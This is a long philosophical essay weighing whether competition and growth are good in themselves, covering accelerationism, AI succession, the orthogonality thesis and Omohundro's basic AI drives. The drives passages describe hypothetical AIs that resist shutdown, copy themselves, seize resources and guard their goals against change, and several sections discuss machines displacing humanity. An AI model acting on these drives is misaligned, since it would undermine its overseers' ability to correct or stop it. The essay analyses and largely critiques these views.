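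A person who values novelty should therefore want to shape competition, with many separate contests for different prizes, regular changes to the tasks, and some way to stop one winner from taking over all of them. They may still want a lot of rivalry, because coevolution is a good way to find things that nobody would have thought to look for. But because they would want rivalry for what it finds, they would have reason to restrict it wherever it began to make everything the same.

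## How do accelerationists and advocates of AI succession defend growth?

Nick Land, an English philosopher, has argued against restricting competition for about thirty years. "Top-down control is inhibition," he wrote in a mid-1990s book review quoted in Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*. At the University of Warwick, he and a circle of students and artists treated markets and computers as parts of one runaway process that would leave humans behind. He left academia in 1998 and became known again in the 2010s as a theorist of neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy. The academic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" in 2008 for Land's view that capitalism is unstoppable and that politics only gets in its way.

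### Land's argument from intelligence

Land made his main argument about goals in blog posts, later collected in a book called *Xenosystems*. He starts from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's observation that almost any goal gives a mind reasons to stay alive, use its resources efficiently, get more of them and find new ways of doing things. Omohundro called these the "basic AI drives". For example, an AI whose goal is to cure malaria can't do it if someone has switched it off.

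Land thinks such drives serve no further end, though most people see them as means to one. In a post that Malcolm Pollack discusses in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land wrote that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argued that nature has only ever produced final goals through "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that the desire for something useful grows until creatures want it for its own sake. Since intelligence is useful for nearly everything, he expects a mind that keeps improving itself to end up wanting intelligence above all.

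The remark about hypertrophy is plausible, but it counts against his conclusion. If means can turn into ends, then there are real ends besides survival and intelligence. Friendship probably began as a useful alliance, yet someone who gives up a promotion to nurse a dying friend isn't using the friend to get ahead. Yudkowsky gave a similar account of evolution and concluded that people have many final goals.

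Land also argued that we should want intelligence to grow whatever it does to our values. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi far more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he can't foresee, since only someone who has taken it can think the changes through. Land asked whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He called the desire to take the pill the "will-to-think" and said that refusing it was self-contradictory.

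Jessica Taylor, who quotes this passage in *Book Review: Xenosystems* (2024), was inclined to agree with him. She argued that values we have thought about are better than values we haven't, and that most human values don't yet cover the choices a superintelligence would face. For example, a rabbit has no opinion about how to arrange the stars into computers, and people are not much better prepared to judge.

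One of her readers objected that Gandhi has more than two choices. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that puts his values at less risk, or first work out what it would mean for a change in values to be a mistake. The objection is good, because trusting intelligence to answer a question doesn't require trusting every process that produces intelligence. Coherent extrapolated volition also relies on more thought, but it is based on what people would want if they thought more, so it matters whose values the thinking starts from, whereas for Land it doesn't.

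### Can intelligence and goals vary independently?

Land called his opponents "orthogonalists", after the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defined this as the thesis that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. Bostrom allowed some exceptions, since a very simple mind can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay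 intelligent for long.

Bostrom agreed with Omohundro that minds with very different goals would share certain drives, and one of these is a problem for Land's argument. A mind is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to stop the goal from changing. If a paperclip maximiser foresees that an upgrade would make it lose interest in paperclips, it will look for a different one, just as Gandhi could look for a different pill.

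The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom noted that it doesn't imply that they are easy to build. Land cares more about which minds will last. After describing the choice between thinking and refusing to think, he asked, "Who's going to win?" Both could be right if a paperclip maximiser can be built but would lose to minds devoted to intelligence.

It isn't obvious that minds that value intelligence for its own sake would outcompete others. A mind that wants paperclips in the distant future also has reason to get smarter and gather resources first. Taylor pointed out that a paperclip maximiser and an AI with humane values would agree on most priorities for perhaps millions of years. Both would build computers, harvest the Sun's energy and send probes to other stars. They would differ over what she called "luxury consumerism", meaning what they finally use those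 resources for. Competition could favour the mind that values intelligence for its own sake only once the others began using resources for their final goals instead of further growth.

Keeping a goal may also take resources. A mind whose understanding of physics keeps changing has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. Bostrom himself said that a mind might drop part of its goal if storing that part took more resources than it was worth. The effect is probably small for a superintelligence, but small disadvantages add up if the competition goes on long enough, as Metzger argued on SL4. So Land may be right about some very long contests between close rivals, which is a much weaker claim than that intelligence has only one possible purpose.

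Taylor rejected both orthogonality and what Land called the "diagonal". She thought that greater intelligence makes a mind's preferences more consistent, so intelligence and preferences aren't independent, but that consistent minds can still want different things. She therefore suggested a position between the two.

### What does Land want?

Land comes closer than anyone else in this dispute to saying that growth through competition is good in itself, though he prizes intelligence and values competition for producing it. Taylor quotes him as writing that even the dimmest struggle towards more intelligence is "immanently 'good'", and that "Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us".

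Taylor found a tension in Land's position. Land admired the idea of a government run like a business that constantly learns, in effect simulating the selection that would otherwise come from outside. She argued that if such a government worked well enough, nobody would gain by leaving it, and it could become a singleton. She wasn't sure that Land would object to that. If he wouldn't, then he too valued rivalry only as a means.

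Land's recent statements are mostly forecasts. He told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (2025), that "The acceleration isn't progress. It's a kind of entropy with speed attached." He advised cooperating with it: "You can't command the process, but you can move with it." He described history to Compact as a directed process and saw today's language models as a victory for his side, because engineers train them without knowing what goes on inside.

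The *New Yorker* profile *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes Land's visit to San Francisco, where young employees of AI companies gathered round him at a fire pit. The musician Grimes asked whether people could turn the machines towards human ends or whether AI would eat the universe. She said she felt an urge to make it stop and see more beauty. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

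He may be right, but her change of mind would be poor evidence that the outcome was good, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could presumably convince her of the opposite.

### Alexander's answer

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander agrees with much of Land's forecast but hates the future it predicts. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) names competition that makes everyone give up something they value after Moloch, an ancient god to whom people sacrificed their children.

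One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each one costs every farm $1. If they all pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. Whatever the others do, any owner who stops filtering saves $300 and loses $1, so without some way to enforce the agreement, they all eventually stop filtering and earn nothing.

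Alexander feared that competition would force people to give up love, art and everything else they enjoy, as the filters were given up. Land had recommended complying with whatever decides who survives, which neoreactionaries call Gnon, from the reversed initials of "Nature or Nature's God". Alexander answered that compliance wouldn't save anyone, because nothing in the process protects the people who help it along. He also considered a strict state that shut out harmful competition, but thought that unrestrained rivals abroad would beat it. He hoped instead for a "Gardener", a superintelligence powerful enough to end such contests everywhere and willing to use its power for human values.

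Alexander's argument for a Gardener is close to Bostrom's case for a singleton. The Gardener has to keep caring about humans after it becomes smarter than everyone else, which would be impossible if Land were right that every superintelligence ends up caring only about intelligence. Alexander's essay gives good reasons to want to stop the contest, but showing that anyone could stop it requires something like the orthogonality thesis.

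### Effective accelerationism and the physics of life

In 2022 a more cheerful version of accelerationism spread through the technology industry. Its name, effective accelerationism or e/acc, plays on effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI. The pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its main ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose computer chip company is called Extropic.

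Jezos and bayeslord claimed that the physicist Jeremy England's work shows the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy. They saw evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways to do this, and concluded that people should help speed up the process.

England's theory builds on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Suppose a system changes from one state to another while releasing heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*. Then

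ln [*P*(forward) / *P*(reverse)] = *Q* / *kT*,

where *k* is a constant of nature and the reverse process is the same film played backwards. In other words, the more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to undo itself. A billiard ball weighing 170 grams and rolling at two metres a second has 0.34 joules of energy, which friction turns into heat. At room temperature, *Q*/*kT* is about 8 × 10¹⁹. The odds against the table giving that heat back and setting the ball rolling again are a number with more than 36 billion billion digits.

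England extended this to compare two states, A and B, that a system might reach from the same starting point. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that the logarithm of *P*(A)/*P*(B) is a sum of four terms. Other things being equal, A is more likely than B if:

- A is closer to thermal equilibrium, the state a system settles into when nothing disturbs it;
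- the system could more easily get back from A to where it started;
- the paths to A dissipate more energy on average;
- those paths vary less in how much they dissipate.

Only the term for average dissipation clearly supports the e/acc story, and the other terms can outweigh it. For example, if the dissipation term favours a dish of living algae over a dish of dead sludge by 3, but the other terms together favour the sludge by 5, the sum is −2 and the algae are about a seventh as likely as the sludge.

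England told Scientific American that life should be "as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (England, 2015) was more careful, proposing a mechanism of self-organisation that "may be applicable in a broad class of driven many-body systems". A system is "driven" when an outside source keeps supplying it with energy that can do work, as sunlight does for algae.

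*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation but argues that it can't support what e/acc builds on it. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. A tree may absorb rather more of the light, but most of the energy would dissipate without it. Mercury has no life, yet it dissipates roughly as much energy as Earth, because it is much smaller but gets much stronger sunlight. To predict whether life will arise on a planet, someone still has to study its chemistry, as they would without the theory. And the universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy, so it doesn't meet England's conditions.

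### From a tendency to a goal

Even a strong physical tendency toward an outcome wouldn't show that anyone should aim for it. Jezos and bayeslord first describe what they think physics makes likely, then turn it into a goal by saying that e/acc "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'", even though physics contains no will.

They also change what they are measuring. Early in the notes, successful matter turns free energy into *entropy*, but by the time they state the goal, great civilisations turn it into *utility*. Someone who wanted as much entropy as possible could burn every forest and oil well for no purpose, whereas pursuing utility requires saying what is useful and to whom, which England's equation can't determine.

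The tendency wouldn't need a movement to support it if it were as strong as gravity, and people who can resist it need a reason to go along with it. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wants the nutrients in her body for younger living things. Nobody would accept that reason from a doctor, even if he described the nitrogen cycle accurately.

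Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument for markets, which doesn't depend on England. Like Hayek, they think no central authority can know enough to steer a complex society. They add that central control fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, and that it tends to suppress variety. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that, roughly, the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to how much its members vary in fitness. A society that lets people try many things will therefore adapt faster.

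This is the instrumental claim that competition tends to produce good things, and ordinary economic life provides a lot of evidence for it. Fisher's theorem supports it less than they suggest. Selection uses up variation, as Yudkowsky told Metzger, so unrestricted competition can destroy the variety they want to keep. Successful competitors may also reduce variety on purpose. One of Taylor's readers remarked that capitalists who reach the top start lobbying for barriers to entry. A government that breaks up a monopoly exercises top-down control, but it may leave the market with more variety.

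Jezos and bayeslord care about more than growth. They want the "light of consciousness/intelligence" to spread to the stars, though they don't mind if machines carry it. They told readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because unconscious minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They gave no evidence for this beyond the idea that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence is great enough. Bostrom's scenario of mindless outsourcers describes how unconscious minds could have the advantage instead. If they do, acceleration could eliminate the consciousness that Jezos and bayeslord hope to spread, so their case for a good future relies heavily on a guess about consciousness.

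The investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a wider audience in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which called for keeping the "techno-capital upward spiral" going forever. Andreessen has called Land his favourite philosopher, and both men want to speed up the same process, but they expect very different outcomes for humans. The manifesto presents technology and markets as serving people and making them richer, whereas Land said in 1994 that "Nothing human makes it out of the near future."

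### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine by rewarding it), argues that AI will probably take over from humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He made the case in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, a few months after sharing computing's Turing Award. On the podcast, he gave four reasons: no single authority decides for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton concluded that the future belongs to AIs or to humans enhanced by them.

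The last step is doubtful among humans, since physicists rarely run countries, but it seems more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees. The lack of a single authority, which Sutton also relies on, doesn't make an agreement to restrict AI impossible. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government. AI would be much harder to restrict, because its makers stand to gain so much more from it.

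Sutton's argument is a forecast, but he also said that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them, much as Moravec did. He regards the arrival of designed minds as a great new stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life, so he seems to value it partly for its own sake. But he values that someone designed these minds and understands how they work, which doesn't involve competition. He also said that change should be voluntary, which is a demanding condition because most of the people whom AI would succeed have never agreed to be succeeded.

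### Faggella on worthy successors

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, thinks it matters a great deal which machines take over. He calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and so morally valuable that we would be glad for it to decide the future in our place. His two main requirements are that the successor be conscious and that it be able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025.

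This makes continuing growth part of what is good in itself, but Faggella doesn't trust competition to produce it. He warns that companies and countries racing one another may build something powerful but unconscious, and he wants governments to coordinate first. He therefore rejects the claim that whatever wins is probably better. He would consider a civilisation of unconscious machines a failure, however fast it grew.

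His test is hard to apply because nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious, and a system trained on human writing can talk convincingly about feelings whether or not it has any. His proposal is also closer to value preservation than its name suggests. We would choose the successor by our own standards, and a machine that met them would carry some of our values into the future.

### Hanson on cultural drift

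Robin Hanson's recent work is mainly about human societies. In essays since 2024, including "Beware Cultural Drift" in Quillette, he argues that cultures used to stay healthy because there were thousands of them and the bad ones died out. A village with foolish customs starved, or its neighbours conquered it. Today there are far fewer separate cultures, they copy one another's elites, and wealth and peace protect them from their mistakes. Companies still compete, so technology keeps improving. But deep values now change quickly with little selection to correct them, and Hanson thinks many of these changes are probably harmful.

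Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. If women have 1.4 children each and a stable population needs 2.1, each generation is a third smaller than the one before. After five generations, about 13 per cent of the original number are left. Meanwhile, small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, keep doubling. Hanson expects groups like these to inherit the world, and thinks that much of what modern people care about could disappear with the culture that produced it.

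He therefore wants societies to treat adaptiveness, roughly the ability to survive and spread, as a goal. One way would be to choose a long-term measure of success and use betting markets to estimate which policies would raise it. His argument is mostly instrumental and, as a warning, hard to dismiss, since a culture that values science and tolerance can't keep practising them if it has no children.

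Adaptiveness is less convincing as a complete goal. The colonists in Hanson's model of space settlement are extremely adaptive, and they turn everything within reach into more ships. Someone who wants their culture to last needs it to be adaptive *enough*, and will stop giving up other things once it is. Hanson can reply that "enough" depends on the competition, which may leave very little room for anything else. But then we would be pursuing adaptiveness because we had to, and we could still regret what we gave up for it.

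### The Extropians meet again

In January 2026 Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI, nearly thirty years after they argued about it on the Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports the discussion from a firmly pro-AI point of view.

Yudkowsky has changed his mind the most. In 1996 he wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible and was sure that superintelligent minds would behave ethically. Now he says that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die, because nobody can inspect the goals these systems have learned. He regards Friendly AI, the project that followed his early optimism, as a failure. He called for a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and said he would consider the policy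 a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

More defended AI by arguing that everyone alive is ageing and dying, and that advanced AI could help to stop this. He had also wanted unlimited lifespans in 1996, but he listed them then alongside expanding into the universe "without end". Other speakers, whom Mindplex doesn't name, proposed using many imperfect layers of protection instead of one perfect safeguard, or wanted people to enhance their own brains to keep up with the machines. Mindplex also describes a hope that humans and AIs could live together through trade and mutual concessions. This resembles More's earlier argument that powerful beings would have reason to cooperate, and both arguments are weak if humans have nothing to offer the machines.

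In this account, nobody on the panel argued that AI should inherit the world because it would win, or that growth mattered whatever happened to people. More and Yudkowsky were both trying to save human lives, so much of their disagreement is about probabilities. Roughly 100,000 people die of age-related causes every day, or about 365 million in ten years. Suppose AI would end those deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, a ten-year delay would then be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 4.5 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

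Sandberg and Yudkowsky both thought they might have invented the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom later made famous. Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." Mindplex's writer liked this remark and added that misalignment may be one of the things that drive progress. It probably has driven progress among people, who are similar enough in power that they usually have to put up with one another. Yudkowsky is afraid of a mind powerful enough that it wouldn't have to put up with people.

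## Do the philosophical arguments for growth as an end succeed?

According to Mindplex, nobody at the Extropians' 2026 reunion defended growth for its own sake. Others have offered philosophical reasons for doing so, some well over a century old. Most of these reasons fall under six arguments.

### Evolution as a guide

The oldest argument goes like this:

1. Evolution moves in a particular direction, towards more life, complexity or consciousness.
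2. The direction in which evolution moves is good.
3. So we ought to help it along.

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", gave the best-known version of the argument for growth as an end in 1879. He measured life by its breadth as well as its length. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, but the cuttlefish does far more in any hour, so it may well have more life in total. Spencer thought the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct, which produces more life in ourselves, our children and other people.

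Spencer is hard to use in defence of competition, because he expected conduct to reach its highest form only in permanently peaceful societies, where people pursue their own ends without getting in each other's way. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined an even gentler future. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, shortly after his death, matter grows more complex and more conscious until love unites minds all over the Earth at what he called the Omega Point.

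The biologist T. H. Huxley, in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), attacked both premises. Against the first, he pointed out that fitness depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens, microscopic algae and the organisms that turn snow red. Against the second, he wrote that evolution had produced our cruelty as well as our kindness: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He concluded that a society makes moral progress by opposing the struggle for existence and aiming instead at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive".

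Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), worried that if nature is that strong an enemy, morality will probably lose. The philosopher John Dewey, replying to Huxley in a paper also titled *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), argued that humans have to fit into a society as well as a climate, so the kind person may also be the fitter one. His argument holds where a society rewards kindness, but it gives no reason to side with the struggle for existence where a society rewards something else.

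Huxley's second point is an example of the is-ought gap, which David Hume described in 1740. We can't derive what we ought to do from facts alone. For example, the fact that a mushroom is poisonous doesn't imply that you shouldn't eat it, unless we add that you ought to stay alive. The second premise of the argument from evolution supplies the "ought", so the argument is valid, but someone has to defend that premise.

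One defence is that "good" just means "more evolved". Moore tried to rule out every definition of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He reasoned that if "good" meant "more evolved", it would be pointless to ask whether more evolved conduct is good, just as it is pointless to ask whether bachelors are unmarried. But people can sensibly ask the first question and disagree about the answer. Moore concluded that goodness is "simple, unanalysable, indefinable".

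Many philosophers doubt that this open question argument works. William Frankena objected in 1939 that it assumes what it is meant to prove, since anyone who accepts the definition will say that the question only *seems* open. Others compare goodness to water. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and chemists needed experiments to find out, yet water is H₂O. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even if the word "good" and the name of that property differ in meaning.

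But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O. The formula explained why water splits into two gases, and in what proportions. A defender of evolution would need to show a similarly close match between what is more evolved and what is good, which is difficult because evolution has produced parasites that eat their hosts alive.

Moore's criticism of Spencer, in the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics*, doesn't depend on the open-question argument. He complained that Spencer argued at length that some conduct is more evolved and then announced that he had shown it to be better. Elsewhere Spencer said that more evolved conduct is better only if life brings more pleasure than pain, which makes pleasure the standard. Moore agreed that someone could believe, without fallacy, that evolution has been progress on the whole. But they could know this only by judging its results one by one, and after that they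 would hardly need evolution as a guide to what to aim for. He also saw no reason to expect this progress to last, since the same laws of natural selection would produce decline under other conditions.

### Must every agent value power?

Friedrich Nietzsche's writings suggest a different argument, which looks for the goal inside every choice that anyone makes. Nietzsche defined happiness as the feeling "that power is growing, that resistance is overcome". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche*, the scholar Bernard Reginster takes power here to mean overcoming resistance. A climber who wants this kind of power wants the mountain to be hard. In a 2013 book the philosopher Paul Katsafanas built a theory of all action on this idea:

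1. Whenever we act, we aim to meet and overcome resistance.
2. Having this aim is part of what makes something an action, so nobody who acts can avoid it.
3. An aim sets a standard of success for whatever has that aim.
4. So everyone who acts has a reason to seek resistance and overcome it.

Philosophers call such an aim "constitutive", and they usually explain it with chess. Someone who isn't trying to checkmate the opponent isn't really playing, and the aim of checkmate makes some moves good and others bad.

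The first premise is hard to believe about everyday life. In *Normativity and the Will to Power*, Huddleston (2016) says that he is very short-sighted and leaves his glasses in the same place every night because he does not want a challenge in the morning. Someone sitting on a porch with a glass of iced tea doesn't seem to be looking for resistance either. According to Silk's review of Katsafanas's book, *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Katsafanas replies to such cases that even a person watching a sitcom has to stay upright on the couch, pay attention and resist the urge to do something else. But we can put up with an obstacle without aiming at it. Huddleston compares this to a pilot who may have to fly through clouds to get from A to B but isn't aiming at them.

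Katsafanas also says that a small action can be part of a larger one that does aim at resistance, as moving a pen is part of writing a difficult paper. Silk answers that living one's life could count as one large action that includes everything else one does. If everyone wants some challenge in life, every nap would then aim at overcoming resistance, and the first premise would be trivially true.

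Even if the first premise is true, an inescapable aim may not settle what people ought to do. Huddleston imagines economists who spray a potion into the atmosphere that makes everyone try to satisfy as many of their own preferences as possible in everything they do. Nobody could escape this aim, but the potion wouldn't change what people ought to do. He also quotes David Enoch, who argued that "you can't avoid doing this" is no better support for "you should do this" than "you do this" is. Katsafanas replied that he starts from what people aim at and not from what they do, but this doesn't help much, because having an aim is also just a fact about a person. A pessimist such as Arthur Schopenhauer could agree that we can't stop striving for power and say that this is what makes the world so terrible.

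An argument for growth also needs a reason to want *more* power, preferably as much as possible. Katsafanas offers one, which Silk reconstructs as follows. When we act, we aim to approve of our action even when we know everything that caused it. The will to power is always one of the causes, so we are committed to approving of it too. And if we approve of an aim, we can't justify pursuing it less than fully. Silk doubts most of this. A person can be glad she did something and still regret the spite that made her do it, and many people want to make money without wanting to make as much as they can.

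Katsafanas himself allows other values to outweigh power in particular cases. He has good reason to, because a series of carefully plotted murders can also involve overcoming great resistance, as in one of Huddleston's examples.

Even if the whole argument worked, it would not establish the competitive-growth view, because struggle requires neither competition nor growth. A mathematician can struggle with a theorem without having a rival, and a climber can go up the same difficult mountain every summer without getting any better at it. The argument would give each person a reason to overcome her own obstacles, but not a reason to want the universe to become more complex after her death.

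### Useful for almost everything

People who write about AI make a similar argument based on what is useful, starting with Steve Omohundro's "basic AI drives", which Nick Land took to be the only real purposes. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, derives these drives from the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will resist being switched off, try to copy itself and take resources from others, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

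It will also want to improve itself, since a better algorithm helps in every later game. This includes removing inconsistencies from its preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each journey costs $100, she will pay $300 to end up where she started, and then set off again. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so an intelligent machine has reason to find and fix them in advance.

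Finally, it will protect its goals from change, though Omohundro allowed a few odd exceptions. For example, an AI might add a desire for revenge to its goals and tell its enemies, to deter them.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These drives aren't quite universal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. But most goals seem to require energy, matter and time.

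In 2008 a blogger who wrote as Roko proposed turning such means into ends. He called them "universal instrumental values":

1. Almost all agents, whatever they finally want, find certain things useful.
2. A goal based on what almost all agents find useful is more objective than one based on what humans happen to like.
3. So we should want these useful things for their own sake.

Yudkowsky replied in *Invisible Frameworks* that almost every agent also finds travel useful, so by Roko's rule we should drive around without a destination. He noted that Roko's own example, creativity, is something people already like. A commenter, Marcello, suggested a nastier candidate: destroying every agent whose goals differ from one's own. Another reader objected that the losses in such wars are usually too great to make them worth fighting. That may be right, but it would be an odd reason not to treat extermination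 as an ultimate value.

Yudkowsky also accused Roko of counting the same value twice. If a bar of chocolate is worth 10 to you and the drive to the shop is worth −1, the trip is worth 9 when the shop is open and −1 when it is closed, so you go only when it is open. If driving then becomes a final goal worth 3, a trip to the closed shop is worth 2, and you set off knowing that you can't buy anything. People do go for drives, but they go because they enjoy driving, not because cars are useful for buying chocolate.

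Roko's agents agree less than they seem to. A reader called Carl asked Roko to imagine one agent that wants as much pleasure as possible and another that wants as much suffering as possible. Each wants power for agents like itself and would be happy for the world's total power to fall if that helped its own side, so the two don't share a goal.

Omohundro's reasoning also works against Roko's proposal. Agents normally protect the goals they have, so a paperclip maximiser that received Roko's argument would still pursue paperclips and use power only as a means to make them. Roko later accepted most of the criticism. He wrote that finding a universal goal attractive is itself just a preference, which we could reject. He still thought he had put into words a common theme in transhumanism, which he called "techno-worship", but said that a real AI should have the values people already hold.

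Another member of the group, Richard Hollerith, continued to defend a similar idea called "goal system zero", in which an AI's only goal is to get better at achieving goals. Such an AI would make itself more secure, probably send machines out from Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light, and improve its understanding of physics.

### Does competition discover values?

Friedrich Hayek called competition a "discovery procedure". If we knew beforehand who would win a race or write the best exam, he pointed out in 1968, there would be no need to hold one. People sometimes extend this from prices and products to ethics:

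1. Nobody knows in advance which ways of living are best.
2. Competition between ways of living reveals things about them that no planner could have worked out.
3. So we should let competition decide what is valuable.

The first two premises are plausible. John Stuart Mill defended "experiments of living" on similar grounds in 1859. About three million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. They knew what life was like in the East and had a fair idea of life in the West, so their move west was good evidence about both.

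But here the people choosing were the ones who had to live with the result. We can learn less from other contests. The Shakers, a Christian sect in the United States, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and are still known for their beautiful furniture. They were celibate, so they could gain members only by recruiting outsiders or adopting children, and they have now almost died out. We can conclude from this that celibate communities find it hard to last, but not that their members lived badly.

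A defence of competitive growth has to explain why winning matters, because a contest shows only who is good at winning it. In the artificial market that charged AI agents for every word, for example, competition favoured agents that were bad at arithmetic. Hayek argued in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that moral traditions spread when the groups that follow them grow. But he denied that this makes the traditions good, noting that cockroaches had also survived for a long time.

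The idea of discovery also fits badly with the claim that competitive growth is good in itself. Competition can discover which ways of life are valuable only if their value doesn't depend on winning. If winning *made* a way of life valuable, competition could never select the wrong one, and praising it for getting things right would make no sense. Someone who sees competition as a search will want to keep the valuable things it finds. If competition led to friendship and later began to erode it, they would try to protect friendship.

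### Our displaced ancestors

Robin Hanson has put versions of the next argument to people who fear AI:

1. We replaced ancestors who would have disliked many of our values.
2. We don't regret that they gave way to us.
3. Our successors will be related to us as we are to our ancestors.
4. So we may not object if they replace us.

"Replace" can mean very different things. Parents grow old and leave the world to children they brought up. Our species outlasted the Neanderthals, who left a little of their DNA in many of us. European settlers took over North America partly by killing the people who lived there. Moore noticed how easily his contemporaries treated conquest as progress. They supposed that the "higher races" tended to survive the lower, and he summed up the evidence as "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." Whether the third premise is true depends on how our successors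 take over. Machines that seized power by force would be much more like the settlers than like our children.

The second premise also gives the argument less support than it seems to. Many people alive today exist only because the Second World War brought their grandparents together. They can be glad to be alive and still think the war was a catastrophe, and their gladness doesn't oblige them to accept another one.

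It also doesn't follow that our ancestors had no right to object. A medieval monk who foresaw how many of us would give up his religion would have had good reason, by his own standards, to try to prevent it. We can think he was wrong about religion without thinking he should have kept quiet. If the same rule applies to everybody, each generation may try to pass on what it values, including ours.

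The argument does work against people who object only that the future will be different. Suppose someone thinks it is good that modern Europeans replaced the monk's contemporaries, because modern Europeans no longer burn heretics. By the same standard, she should welcome successors who are gentler still, even if she finds them strange. But she would be judging them by how they behave, as Daniel Faggella wants to judge his worthy successors, and not by whether they had won.

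### What growth brings with it

The most appealing argument for growth relies on its record:

1. Growth through competition has produced consciousness, cooperation and beauty.
2. It will go on producing them.
3. These things are good.
4. So we should make growth our goal.

The first premise is largely true. Flowers are colourful because plants compete for the attention of insects and birds. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply most of their energy, descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside other cells.

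The cells of an animal's body, however, cooperate largely because they have little to gain by competing. Nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg and so carry almost the same genes, and only eggs and sperm normally pass those genes on. Cancer results when a line of cells multiplies at the expense of the rest of the body. Competition between animals favoured those whose bodies suppressed competition among their cells. Someone who wants more cooperation may therefore have to want less competition at some level.

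The second premise is a forecast, and Bostrom's mindless outsourcers show one way it could fail. The argument would be flawed even if the forecast were certain, because if we want growth for the consciousness, cooperation and beauty it brings, then those are our goals and growth is a means to them or a sign of them. Moore allowed that the more evolved might be "a criterion, because a concomitant, of the better", meaning that the two might always go together, but we could check this only if we already knew what is better.

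Signs also become unreliable when people aim at them. A patient's temperature usually falls as she gets over the flu, but a doctor who cared only about lowering it could put her in an ice bath, which wouldn't cure her.

If these other goods ever began to disappear as growth continued, anyone who had accepted the argument would have to choose between them and growth. Someone who thinks growth should stop if consciousness begins to disappear never valued growth for its own sake. Those who think it should continue do value it for its own sake, but they can no longer offer consciousness as a reason.

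### Three test cases

Growth could be good in itself even if every argument for it failed. Nobody has proved that happiness is good either. When there is no proof, philosophers often imagine a world that contains the supposed good without the things that normally accompany it, and ask whether that good still seems worth having.

Moore did this with beauty by imagining two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. A believer in growth could likewise say that I. J. Good's civilisation of unconscious machines is better than a lifeless rock. By 1912, however, Moore had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness.

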